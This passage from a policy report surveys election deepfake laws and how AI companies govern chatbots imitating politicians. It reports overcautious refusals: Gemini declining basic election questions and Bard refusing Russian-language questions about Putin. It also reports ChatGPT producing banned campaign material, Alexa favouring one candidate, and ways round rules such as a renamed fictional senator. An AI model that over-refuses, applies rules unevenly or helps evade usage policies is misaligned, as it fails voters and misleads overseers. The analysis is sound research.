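In June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws, according to *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), an article by Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver. Twenty-eight of these states require disclosure. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, ban certain deepfakes even if they are labeled. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* gives the same total for July but lists Oregon as a fourth state with a ban. Oregon's statute requires campaigns to disclose manipulated media, so the Conference's classification looks more accurate.

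The total covers all laws passed, including some that no longer have much force. Public Citizen's *Tracker* marks Hawaii's law as struck down, and a court has also struck down one of California's. Minnesota's ban is still in force while a challenge continues.

In 2019, Texas passed *S.B. No. 751*, which makes it a crime to produce a "deep fake video" and get it into circulation during the last 30 days before an election, if the aim is to hurt a candidate or sway the result. The video must appear to show a real person doing something they did not do, and its maker must have intended to deceive. The maximum penalty is a year in jail.

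The law covers only video, so a call like Kramer's would not have violated it. The most obvious gap is the 30-day limit. For the election of 3 November 2026, the period began on 4 October, months after the Republican committee's Talarico video in March and the singing Talarico in June. Zelly Martin, who studies communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that by the time the law applies, "a lot of the damage is already going to have been done". As a state representative, Talarico had proposed *H.B. No. 2795*, which would have deleted the 30-day limit, but the limit was still in force when the fakes of him appeared.

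A ban that requires intent to deceive can work much like a disclosure rule. Texas law has no exception for labelled videos, but a prosecutor would find it hard to show intent to deceive if someone had put "this is AI, he never said this" across the screen. The Talarico video would have been a less clear case because its "AI GENERATED" label was faint and in the corner. The committee could have cited the label as evidence that it didn't intend to deceive, while the prosecutor could have argued that the label was hard to see.

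Maryland's ban, which took effect on 1 June 2026, is newer and in some ways broader. It covers images and audio as well as video, applies to people who act recklessly as well as knowingly, and carries a penalty of up to five years in prison. However, Langehennig notes that the law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, potential voter or ballot petition, without defining harm, and that misleading voters about a candidate is not automatically enough. The ban would clearly cover a fake that told people to vote on the wrong day, but it might not cover one that gave Vale the wrong position on farm subsidies.

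Disclosure laws require a label on AI fakes rather than banning them. A Louisiana law from June 2026 requires a clear warning on certain campaign advertisements that use AI to depict a candidate falsely. Omitting the warning can bring a fine of up to $2,000 and two years in prison. The law excludes candidates for federal office, including Congress. A second Louisiana law requires calls that use AI to reproduce a public figure's voice to disclose this at the beginning. Besides a disclosure, Colorado requires the file's metadata to record which tool made the fake and when. Most states with a time limit apply their rules only in the 90 days before an election, according to MultiState.

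Langehennig points out that voters learn from these warnings how an advertisement was made, but not whether its accusations are true. The warnings are still easier to defend in court than a ban, because the speaker can go on speaking. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that they are also a fairly weak remedy.

Some states have no rule. In 2026, AI-generated advertisements ran in Kansas's US Senate race and in a Missouri House race. Higginbotham (2026) reports in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* that neither state required the sponsors to tell voters that the ads used AI. A Missouri bill passed the state senate in May but failed the same month.

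Not everyone thinks the remaining states should pass deepfake laws. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) argues that legislators reflexively define a technology and then ban it. If they define AI narrowly, a liar can switch to another tool, and if they define it broadly, the law may cover ordinary video editing. S. 1213, for example, includes in its definition of AI any processing technique "of similar or greater complexity". The criticism has merit, because a forged recording of Vale misleads voters just as badly if a human mimic made it. But laws against deception can also contain poor definitions, such as of who counts as a candidate. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under laws that did not mention AI, and lost. The state passed two deepfake laws in the summer of 2024, too late to apply to calls made that January.

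### Europe and South Korea

The European Union requires disclosure all year round. Article 50 of its AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, divides the duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers of a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks.

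Deployers have to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the deepfake is part of an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, the deployer need only disclose that the work contains such material, in a way that does not spoil it. A comedian using a cloned Vale could presumably do this with a small caption instead of a full-screen notice. Deadpan satire of the kind that *The Onion* defended may not count as "evidently" satirical, though. The Act does not treat people acting in a purely personal capacity as deployers, so someone who makes a deepfake of a minister for fun and posts it has no duty under Article 50. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

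South Korea went much further. Since January 2024, its election law has banned campaigning with AI-made sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality. The ban covers the 90 days before an election and applies even to labelled material. Before that period, such material is allowed if it is labelled. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March.

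The South Korean ban also applies to candidates' avatars of themselves. Yoon Suk Yeol's winning campaign in the 2022 presidential race used an avatar of him, "AI Yoon", to answer voters' questions. That avatar would now be illegal in the last three months of a campaign, when it would be most useful. The ban is simple to enforce because officials need not decide whether a fake is harmful, misleading or unauthorised. But it forbids realistic avatars that candidates have approved and labelled, even though these deceive nobody.

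In 2025 Denmark's government proposed an amendment to the copyright act that would give everyone, including politicians, a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, voice and other personal characteristics. Sharing such an imitation publicly would require the person's permission at any time of year, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. The draft makes an exception for satire, parody, caricature and criticism of those in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests.

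This would give Vale roughly the claim that American publicity law denies her, against a realistic fake that neither sells anything nor damages her reputation, but it would not stop the cows. Attack advertisements such as the Talarico video would be the difficult cases, because their makers would no doubt describe them as criticism of those in power.

### Do any of these laws reach a text chatbot?

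Most of these rules are about faces and voices. In testimony to Vermont's lawmakers, Adam Kuckuk of the National Conference of State Legislatures gave the usual definition of deepfakes as "images, video or audio" (Kuckuk (2025)). A typed answer in Vale's name falls outside this definition. The table shows whether each of the main rules covers text, what triggers it, and whether a label is enough to comply.

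| Rule | Trigger | Is a label enough? | Covers text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: fraudulent misrepresentation | A federal candidate or agent poses as a rival's campaign to damage it, or anyone poses as a campaign to raise money | Yes, if it ends the deception | Yes |
| US: posing as a federal officer | Someone pretends to be an officer and acts as one | Yes, if it ends the pretence | Yes |
| US: robocall limits | An AI voice calls without the consent required | No | No |
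| US: S. 1213 (not passed) | Someone knowingly spreads deceptive AI media about a federal candidate | Not automatically | No |
| Texas | A deceptive video appears within 30 days of an election | Not automatically | No |
| Maryland | A realistic fake spreads materially false information, with harm to a voter done or intended | No | No |
| Most other states with a law | An election deepfake lacks a label, often only within 90 days of the vote | Yes | Rarely |
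| EU: Article 50 | A chatbot, a deepfake or certain published text lacks disclosure | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | A realistic fake is used to campaign within 90 days of an election | No | No |
| Denmark (2025 proposal) | Someone shares a realistic imitation without consent | No | No |

New York's definition of deceptive media includes "text", but the material must also be "visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality", a test that written text seems unlikely to meet. Texas legislators considered a bill to extend the state's deepfake ban to AI-generated "written text". Public Citizen's tracker lists the state's deepfake bills from the 2025 regular session as failed. An older Texas law made it an offence to misstate the source of a campaign message, which could have covered text written in a rival's name, but the state's highest criminal court struck it down in 2024 for violating the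 First Amendment.

Most state deepfake laws don't cover text, so a campaign can avoid them by inventing an opponent's position in writing. There are good reasons to leave text out. People have always misquoted politicians, and a law against false written statements about candidates would apply to a great deal of ordinary campaigning. A recording also carries more weight as evidence than written text. But written imitations can be convincing without a face or voice, as the *Question Time* experiment showed.

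Many of these laws could, however, cover a voice bot such as Dean.Bot, which spoke in an imitation of Phillips's voice. Its notice would probably have protected it under a disclosure rule, and it would have been lawful in Texas regardless, because it was not a video.

Bot-disclosure laws concern whether people know they are dealing with a bot, regardless of whom it imitates. California's law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone online with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and influence their vote or sell them something. A person who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable under this law.

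To apply the statute to a campaign's texting bot, a prosecutor would have to prove that the campaign intended to mislead voters about the bot's nature and to deceive them about what it said. A campaign whose bot passed as a volunteer but gave accurate answers might therefore have a defence. The statute also defines "online" by reference to public websites and applications, so it may not cover ordinary text messages. Campaigns would still be unwise to rely on either point. NPR described California and North Dakota as requiring campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, and a single sentence of disclosure would avoid the dispute. Other states' bot laws are often about commerce. Maine's applies to chatbots used in trade, and Utah's requires some businesses to disclose that they are using AI if a customer asks.

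Federal telephone law does little to restrict impersonation by text message. The FCC's 2024 ruling covers artificial voices, so it doesn't apply to texts. Rules on automatic dialling can apply, but they depend on how a campaign sends a message and whether the recipient agreed to get it, not on who or what wrote it.

A campaign's duty would be clearer in Europe. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, its chatbot must disclose that it is a machine by the first exchange, whatever its maker's intentions. The article also requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A press office that checks and publishes an AI-drafted statement from Vale can therefore omit the label. A bot that answers thousands of voters without review cannot use that exception, although a private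 reply to one voter may not count as publication.

None of these disclosure rules requires the bot to tell voters whether Vale approved its answers or which answers came from her record. California's law and Article 50 also don't require it to repeat the disclosure. If the bot makes the required disclosure in its first message and announces Vale's vote on the farm bill in its tenth, the campaign may have complied with all the bot-disclosure rules. A screenshot of the tenth message would show no label and would not preserve the invisible mark that Article 50 requires in generated text.

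## What do AI companies allow?

AI companies control imitations of politicians mainly through usage policies and behaviour rules. A usage policy binds the people who use a product, and the company can suspend the account of anyone who breaks it. Behaviour rules shape what the model writes, through training or a system prompt, before anyone uses the answer. A request that complies with one may still break the other.

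Companies need both because a request rarely shows how the output will be used. A made-up quotation from Senator Vale could end up in a novel, a lesson on spotting fakes or a leaflet the night before an election. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, acknowledges that abuses such as scams are "difficult to address at the level of model behavior" because they depend on what people do with the content afterwards.

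### OpenAI's ban on campaigning

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using the company's products for impersonation, defamation or political campaigning. They also prohibit using someone's likeness, including a realistic image or voice, without that person's consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

OpenAI lists impersonation among ways to manipulate or deceive people, next to fraud and spam. A user who asks ChatGPT to play a senator in a private chat deceives nobody, so the ban probably does not apply. The rule on using a person's likeness also depends on whether people could be confused. OpenAI had a more specific rule in January 2024. Users could not create chatbots posing as candidates or government officials, Fung reported in *OpenAI sets rules to combat election misinformation. It's been tried before*. OpenAI shut down Dean.Bot the same month.

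The campaigning ban is much wider. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a 2026 help article, defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. The article rules out public-facing campaign chatbots, automated texts and calls, and messages tailored to particular groups of voters, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". It also rules out fake endorsements and fake letters from voters. The restrictions apply to every user, including candidates and supporters' groups.

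OpenAI's ban applies even if the politician consents. If Vale commissioned a chatbot, labelled it clearly and promised to stand by every answer, it would still break the rule. So would a bot that spoke as her assistant rather than as Vale. Mark Sewards's bot for constituents in Leeds would be a harder case. Helping someone with a housing problem does not obviously promote a candidate, but a bot that makes an MP seem attentive may do so indirectly.

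Campaigns can still use ChatGPT for work that a person directs. OpenAI allows research summaries, internal briefings, brainstorming for slogans, and help with speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. A speechwriter may ask for a floor speech in the first person as Vale, because Vale will read it, change it and answer for it. A volunteer could presumably also read a ChatGPT-drafted script to voters by phone, but the campaign could not send the same words as a mass text. OpenAI's distinction depends on scale and on who delivers the message, so even an accurate text message can be prohibited.

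OpenAI says the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI. In 2024 it gave a slightly different reason, that it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Both are reasons for a temporary ban, but OpenAI has kept the ban through two major election years without announcing what would end it.

OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners, and gives national security work as an example. Such work otherwise requires the company's review and approval. An intelligence agency that wanted to use OpenAI's models to build something like the CIA's virtual presidents would have to apply for permission, even though voters would never see the result.

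### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec is more permissive than the usage policies. It ranks instructions by authority. Developers and users can change many of the lower-level rules, but no one can override those at the top level, called "root". One root rule forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups. The Spec allows political content for a broad audience, including content about a named politician.

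OpenAI illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, a user asks for a persuasive speech on why "Candidate X" is the best choice, and the model should write it. In the second, a 41-year-old father of two daughters who is interested in AI policy plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer relevant information and the general arguments for the other candidate, but not an appeal built around his age and children. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

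ChatGPT may therefore write a speech for Vale that the usage policy doesn't let the user send to a million voters. The model's own rule is about targeting, which ChatGPT can often see in the request, but it usually can't see how the user will distribute the speech.

The Spec also directs the model to comply with requests for role-play or creative work without imposing an objective point of view. The model may write things that are untrue if a reasonable user would not expect the truth. In one example, a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, and the model supplies an unemployment rate and attributes it to the Ministry of Finance. By that reasoning, the sketch in which Vale consults the cows should be allowed.

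The rules are less clear about her realistic quotation to reporters. By default the model should not mislead anyone, including third parties, but a user can override this rule with an explicit instruction. A root rule forbids helping with illicit behaviour, and it would apply if the user revealed a plan to defraud voters. However, OpenAI also wants the model to assume good intentions in most cases and never to ask users their purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. Someone who asks for the quotation without giving a reason may well get it.

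In the October 2025 version of the Spec, the sections on politics, honesty and creative work contain no special rule for speaking as a named, living person. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to the Spec on 18 August 2026 that added guidance on teenagers, on being clear about a model's limits and on questions with false or unsupported premises. None of the listed changes concerns imitating real people, but the guidance on premises should help when someone asks why Vale voted against a cap that she supported.

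Some of the general rules are also useful for describing politicians. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The model should attribute possible reasons to reports, or present them as possibilities, and add that nobody has officially confirmed them. The same rule would bar a model from confidently explaining why Vale has stayed silent on the farm bill. It would help little when the model plays Vale, because the character would be expected to know her own reasons.

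### Claude's rule about public figures

Anthropic has a stricter rule for its own apps. Its Korean documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) reproduces the English system prompt of 1 September. Under that prompt, Claude will write creative content about fictional characters but avoids writing content about "real, named public figures". It also avoids persuasive content that attributes fictional quotations to them.

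The first part is best read as telling Claude to avoid sketches, stories and in-character speeches about real politicians, because the sentence begins with creative writing. Taken literally, it would also stop Claude from summarising a senator's voting record, but it can't be meant to, because the same prompt describes Claude as able to discuss virtually any topic factually. On this reading, the cow sketch and the fake quotation would both be off limits, although American law treats them very differently. The word "avoids" also leaves some discretion, and different users may get different answers.

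The prompt allows far more when users ask for arguments. If a user wants the case for a political position, Claude should give the best case its defenders would make, even if it strongly disagrees. It should present the case as theirs and end with opposing views or disputed facts. Claude can refuse because of possible harm only when the position is very extreme, such as support for targeted political violence. A student preparing to debate Vale could therefore get the best arguments for a subsidy cap without Claude speaking as her.

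Claude may write freely about a fictional senator, so a user who wants it to play a real one could invent a "Senator Dale" with the same state, votes and favourite phrases. Anthropic has closed this kind of loophole for drawings by telling Claude to treat a description that clearly identifies a protected cartoon character as if it named the character. The prompt has no similar instruction for politicians, so Claude would have to rely on judgement.

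Claude is also instructed not to speculate about anyone's motives unless the user specifically asks. When it discusses current officeholders without a web search, it should warn that its information may be out of date, because its reliable knowledge ended in June 2026. It may refuse to give a one-word verdict on a controversial figure and explain why a longer answer would be better.

Anthropic's *System Prompts* shows that Claude Opus 4.7 already had almost the same rule in April 2026. According to the same page, these prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps, but not to the Claude API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. A company that uses the API writes its own system prompt and doesn't have to include anything about public figures.

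The published prompt is only part of what Claude receives in the apps. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these documents closely, found that "crucial portions of the system prompt" remain unpublished, including instructions Anthropic adds for particular features. His evidence includes Claude's own description of its instructions, which is an imperfect source, but the published text is best read as the minimum Claude receives.

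Products that developers build on Claude are still subject to the behaviour Anthropic trains into it. The company's constitution, a long statement of Claude's intended character published in January 2026, permits role-play and treats it as performance rather than lying. Developers may give Claude a persona with a different name and personality. But Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, and it should drop a character if the role-play is used to get it to do harm.

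Anthropic's usage policy also binds developers. The company used to ban almost every kind of campaign material, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target voters individually. It also requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Anthropic therefore seems to allow developers to use its API for an authorised Vale bot that is honest, labelled and the same for everyone, although OpenAI would ban it. However, ChatGPT is more accommodating than Claude to an ordinary user who wants to chat with an imitation senator.

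### Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI

Google's generative AI policy, published in December 2024, prohibits impersonating a person, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", so it allows a labelled imitation without the person's consent. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. The policy bans misleading claims about democratic processes if they are meant to deceive, but has no general ban on campaigning.

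Google was much more cautious, and in 2024 it made Gemini decline questions about elections, including simple ones about who was running. This avoided false quotations and partisan answers, but it also blocked sourced summaries, the most useful thing an assistant can offer a voter. Gemini has since begun to answer more election questions, and testers in Scotland included it in their 2026 study of election information.

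AI Studio's ban on unauthorised bots of living politicians is one of Meta's rules for its own services. Meta has separate rules for models that people download. The licence for Llama, its family of downloadable models, bans disinformation, defamatory content and impersonating someone without "consent, authorization, or legal right". The phrase "legal right" leaves room for parody in countries that protect it. The licence does not ban campaigning as such, so a campaign could run an authorised bot on Llama.

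Meta used the word "parody" loosely for chatbots that imitated celebrities. In August 2025 Reuters found flirtatious imitations of Taylor Swift and other stars on Meta's platforms. A Meta employee had made some of them. A spokesman said that the company prohibited direct impersonation but accepted such characters if they were labeled as parody, which some were not. Users can learn from such a label that the bot is not really Swift, but labeling flirtation as parody does not make it comedy. Similarly, a "parody" senator who calmly explained her tax policy would be ordinary role-play.

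xAI, the company behind Grok, has the loosest rules of the six. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 prohibits defamation and violations of a person's privacy or right of publicity, without a specific rule on campaign chatbots. Because American courts seldom apply the right of publicity to political speech, xAI's rule gives politicians little protection from imitation beyond what the law already provides.

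Character.AI bans impersonation. In October 2024 it removed a bot that used the name and photograph of Jennifer Ann Crecente, a teenager murdered in 2006, and said the bot had broken this rule. But it has also hosted imitations of Trump and Putin, so it seems to have regarded labelled imitations of famous people as fiction, or at least tolerated them.

### Pictures, video and voices

Companies have often had separate rules for images, because a realistic picture looks like evidence in a way that typed text does not. In 2024, OpenAI set its image generator, DALL·E, to decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates, although ChatGPT would write about them at length. In March 2025, the company introduced a new image generator and stopped blocking pictures of adult public figures. It let them opt out instead, so politicians have to know about the tool and object.

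For a time, OpenAI let users make a still picture of a serving senator without her consent, but not a video. When it launched the Sora 2 app in September 2025, it blocked videos of living public figures unless they had opted in by recording their own likeness. Users could still depict the dead, though within weeks OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained.

For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI added a rule that ChatGPT should produce a cartoon instead of a photorealistic picture when someone asks for an image that depicts election interference or might discourage voting. This leaves room for political comment while making the scene harder to pass off as a photograph. It is a good compromise, but its scope is narrow. A picture of Vale stuffing a ballot box would become a cartoon, but the rule doesn't seem to cover a picture of her accepting an envelope from a dairy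 lobbyist, though another safeguard might.

OpenAI also marks its images with metadata that records where a file came from and with SynthID, an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot. Anyone can check for both marks with a public tool. The company describes them only for images, so someone who receives a screenshot of a role-played text answer can't check it this way.

Under the Model Spec, a model that can speak should use only the preset voice that the user or developer has chosen, although it may vary its tone, pace and accent. ChatGPT can therefore play Vale, but not in her voice. The rule has "system" authority, so neither users nor developers can switch it off. It would have ruled out Dean.Bot's most distinctive feature, its cloned voice, but the makers of a similar bot could send ChatGPT's text to another company's voice-cloning software.

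Grok was more permissive. When xAI gave it a new image generator in August 2024, users quickly made realistic pictures of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in invented scenes. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised pictures of women and children, X stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The restriction did not cover pictures of fully dressed politicians doing things they had never done.

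### The rules side by side

The table combines usage policies with behaviour rules and gives the date of the versions described above. A dash means those rules do not settle the point.

| Company or product | Role-play | Parody | Consent | Campaign bots | Invented quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025–26) | Model plays along; users may not deceive | Allowed | Needed for a likeness that could confuse people | Banned, even if authorised | No specific rule for the model; users may not deceive or defame |
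| Claude apps (September 2026) | Claude avoids playing real public figures | Claude avoids it if it names a real public figure | Makes no stated difference | — | Claude avoids them in persuasive content |
| Claude through the API (2025–26) | Allowed if it is an open performance | Allowed on the same terms | — | Apparently allowed if disclosed, honest and untargeted | Banned if meant to deceive voters |
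| Google (2024) | Allowed with disclosure | Possible artistic exception | Not needed with disclosure | No general ban | Banned if meant to deceive |
| Meta (2024–25) | No unauthorised bots of living politicians in AI Studio | Accepted with a label | Required, unless the user has a legal right | No general ban for Llama | Banned if defamatory or disinformation |
| xAI (2025) | — | — | Only where publicity or privacy law requires it | No specific ban | Banned if defamatory |
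| Character.AI (2023–24) | Labelled characters tolerated | — | — | — | Notice that everything is made up |

None of these companies has a complete set of rules for speaking as a living politician. Their policies combine older rules about fraud, privacy, campaigning and creative writing, and they hardly cover predicted positions. An assistant breaks no rule in the table if it guesses how Vale will vote, as long as it uses the third person and includes a proper caveat. Without the caveat, it would break only general rules about accuracy and uncertainty.

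The same product can also fall under several companies' rules. Dean.Bot, for example, was subject to both OpenAI's and Delphi's. A politician who wanted an imitation removed might have to work out which of three or four companies had promised not to allow it.

### Do the products follow the rules?

Models do not always behave as their makers intend. OpenAI admits in the Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers with prompts based on more than 100 published behaviour rules, and used other models to judge whether each answer followed the rule. Compliance differed between providers by up to 20 per cent.

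The study's judges included each developer's own models, which makes some of the failures hard to dismiss. If a company's model judges that an answer from the same company's model breaks the company's rule, then the rule is unclear, the answering model is not following it, or the judge is wrong. But the tests covered many kinds of behaviour, from tone to dangerous information, so the results do not measure how often an assistant wrongly agrees to play a senator.

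OpenAI now tests how well its models follow the Spec, using a set of evaluations released in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). These tests can help the company find mistakes, but a model that passed all of them could still write a realistic quotation for Vale, because the Spec does not clearly forbid it.

ChatGPT did not reliably follow OpenAI's campaign rules in their early years. In 2023, Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reported on a Washington Post investigation in which ChatGPT readily produced material that the company had banned. The Mozilla Foundation repeated the test in 2024 with an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription, and in perhaps five minutes it generated campaign advertisements personalised for different kinds of American voter. OpenAI has since replaced the models used in both tests, and the root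 rule against targeted persuasion now covers what Mozilla asked for, so the results do not show how ChatGPT behaves today.

The *Question Time* and European Parliament experiments also show that models will often play a real politician on request. The researchers broke no obvious rule, but a campaign could have sent the same prompts, and the models could not have distinguished it from the researchers.

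Companies can also act against accounts that break their rules. OpenAI has done so, suspending Delphi over Dean.Bot and banning Bentley Hensel over DonBot. However, it suspended Delphi after a newspaper asked about the bot, and the makers of both bots had sought publicity. A texting bot that holds private conversations and does not name its supplier would be harder to find. OpenAI says that it monitors for abuse and publishes reports on what it finds, but those reports describe the cases it caught and can't show how many it missed. Meta also relied on outsiders, removing imitations of Trump from AI Studio after NBC News found them.

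A company's ban also applies only to its own models, as Hensel showed when he moved DonBot to Cloudflare. OpenAI's ban does deny campaigns some of the most capable models, and it makes suppliers consider the risk of losing access. But it affects which model a candidate chatbot uses more than whether the chatbot gets built.

### Do they treat the parties alike?

Refusals can be unfair when they are applied unevenly, even if each one is defensible. In September 2024, Amazon's Alexa told people who asked why they should vote for Donald Trump that it could not promote a candidate, but it gave those who asked about Kamala Harris a list of reasons to support her. Amazon called this an error and fixed it quickly. Either answer would have been reasonable if Alexa had given it for both candidates.

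How a chatbot treats a politician can also depend on the language of the question. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The Silence of the LLMs*, asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard about Russian, Ukrainian and American politicians in three languages. Bard consistently refused to answer questions in Russian about Vladimir Putin, even when Google's search engine had the information. The finding is old, since Google has replaced Bard with Gemini, but it shows how a safeguard that seems neutral in English can protect one politician from scrutiny by the people he governs.

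Anthropic tested even-handedness more systematically in November 2025. It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help for opposing political sides, such as an argument for the Democratic approach to health care and one for the Republican approach. An AI judge rated whether each model helped both sides equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66.

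The test measured refusals separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 per cent of the requests, Opus 4.1 refused 5 per cent, Llama 4 refused 9 per cent and Grok refused almost none. Anthropic designed the test and used Claude as the main judge, so its models' high scores should be read with some caution, although two competitors scored higher. All these models are also more than a year old.

OpenAI announced its own measure of political bias in October 2025 and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of it. That estimate covers all answers, and most people use ChatGPT for things like homework, recipes and code, so even a model that was badly biased about politics would look almost perfect. The share of political answers that showed bias would be more informative.

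These tests mostly compare arguments about issues. They do not include prompts to speak as a Republican senator and then as a Democratic one, write a sketch about each, and invent a quotation for each. A model could score well on questions about health care but agree to mock one party's leaders and refuse to mock the other's. It could also play both senators but give one a thoughtful speech and the other a caricature, a difference that counting refusals would miss. The exaggerated social media personas in Nudo and colleagues' study suggest this could happen.

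Anthropic's rule about public figures doesn't mention party, so in principle it should be fair to both parties. But Claude can apply the rule only if it recognises that a name belongs to a real public figure. The president is easy to recognise, but Claude may mistake a first-term state legislator for a character the user has made up. Claude could therefore be most willing to imitate the politicians with the smallest public records, whom models imitate least accurately.

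## When should an assistant play the part, summarise or refuse?

Company rules settle only some of the requests an assistant gets about Senator Vale, and people who have thought hard about imitation disagree about the rest. Some would have an assistant describe living politicians but never speak as them. Others would have it refuse only deception and otherwise let users imitate powerful people freely. A third group cares most about whether the politician agreed, and a fourth about who will see the text and what they will think it is. Much of this thinking began with laws or deepfakes, so it needs some adapting to fit a typed conversation.

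### Describe politicians, but don't play them

Anthropic comes closest to this view, because it instructs Claude, in the prompt for the Claude apps, to avoid creative writing about real public figures. The prompt gives no reason for the rule, but there is a good case for it. A voter who asks what Vale thinks wants to learn about Vale. A summary can keep her record separate from what the model invents, while a first-person answer tends to blur the two.

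Better models may make misattribution more likely. In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) argue that when software imitates a particular person crudely, it comes across as a caricature and people blame its oddities on the software, but when the imitation is accurate, people trust it and attribute its mistakes to the person. They also cite the obituaries of Mark Felt, the secret source for the Watergate reporting, which credited him with the advice "Follow the money". Only the character based on him in the film *All the President's Men* had said it, and the error arose even though the film was well known and nobody had set out to deceive anyone.

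The rule is also easy to apply, because an assistant that never plays Vale doesn't have to work out whether a user is a student or a forger.

The main objection is that summaries can invent positions too. "Vale opposes farm subsidies" sounds like a fact because it is in the third person, but it turns a vote about the largest farms into a view about all of them. Readers may be less wary of that sentence than of a character in a role-play. Defenders of the rule can reply that a summary can include links to its sources, so readers can find the mistake. That is true, but the protection then comes mostly from the links rather than the third person, so an unsourced summary may be no safer than an openly labelled role-play.

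### Let people imitate the powerful

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American civil liberties group, makes the free-speech case in *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies* (2024). It calls parody and satire "devastatingly effective tools for criticizing the powerful" and argues that the laws against fraud and defamation deal with harmful fakes better than rules aimed at the technology. American law largely supports this position. In *The Right to Lie with AI?*, Stewart and Littau (2026) find strong protection even for false political speech, which they trace to *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 case about a man who lied about winning a military medal.

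FIRE's argument is about what governments may ban, but part of it also applies to companies. Vale has a press office and speechwriters, while a farmer who is angry with her may be bad at writing comedy and have only an assistant to help him. If the few companies that make the best assistants all refuse him, mockery will be limited to people who can write it themselves or pay for it.

FIRE also compares generative AI to a pen or a paintbrush, which is less convincing because an assistant composes the words. Its maker therefore has a responsibility for them that a pen manufacturer doesn't have.

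The free-speech view is harder to defend when someone edits a parody or viewers take it for real. In May 2018 a Belgian party, the Flemish Socialists, released a deepfake of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, point out that the mouth was visibly out of sync and that the fake Trump ended by calling climate change fake, "just like this video". Some commenters on the party's Facebook page still believed it, although they could watch the whole video. Editing can do far more damage. In 2016 someone cut a single word from a speech by Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, the governor of Jakarta, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran rather than his opponents' use of it. He lost his post and went to prison for blasphemy.

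FIRE argues that the person who deceives is to blame, and that the best remedy is usually to reply with the truth. In a statement on California's AB 2839, it compares requiring labels on satire to making a comedian announce every joke.

But having to reply is itself a burden. Rini and Cohen use the term "illocutionary harm" for the wrong of forcing someone to make a statement they did not want to make. They retell a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. Johnson knows that nobody will believe it, but he wants to make the man deny it. The harm can occur even if a fake gets the person's opinions right. Suppose a false quotation has Vale promising to support the farm bill, which she does privately support. She must now confirm it, deny it or look evasive, and any of these may lose her the concession on dairy prices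 she was holding out for.

Satire can do some good, as when a sketch about Vale's vote embarrasses her into explaining it. She has more reason to complain when a fake makes her answer for something she never said. A parody is therefore safest when it mocks what she has done and is absurd in every line, so that no excerpt could pass for a real confession.

### Ask the politician first

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes traced the word "person" to the Latin for a stage disguise or mask, and argued that a representative's words belong to someone else only if that person has authorised them. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) builds a theory on a similar idea, with a forged cheque as its main analogy. A man means to repay a £50 debt, but before he can, his creditor steals his chequebook, forges his signature and pays himself exactly £50. The debtor still has a complaint even though the amount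 is correct, because signing was up to him.

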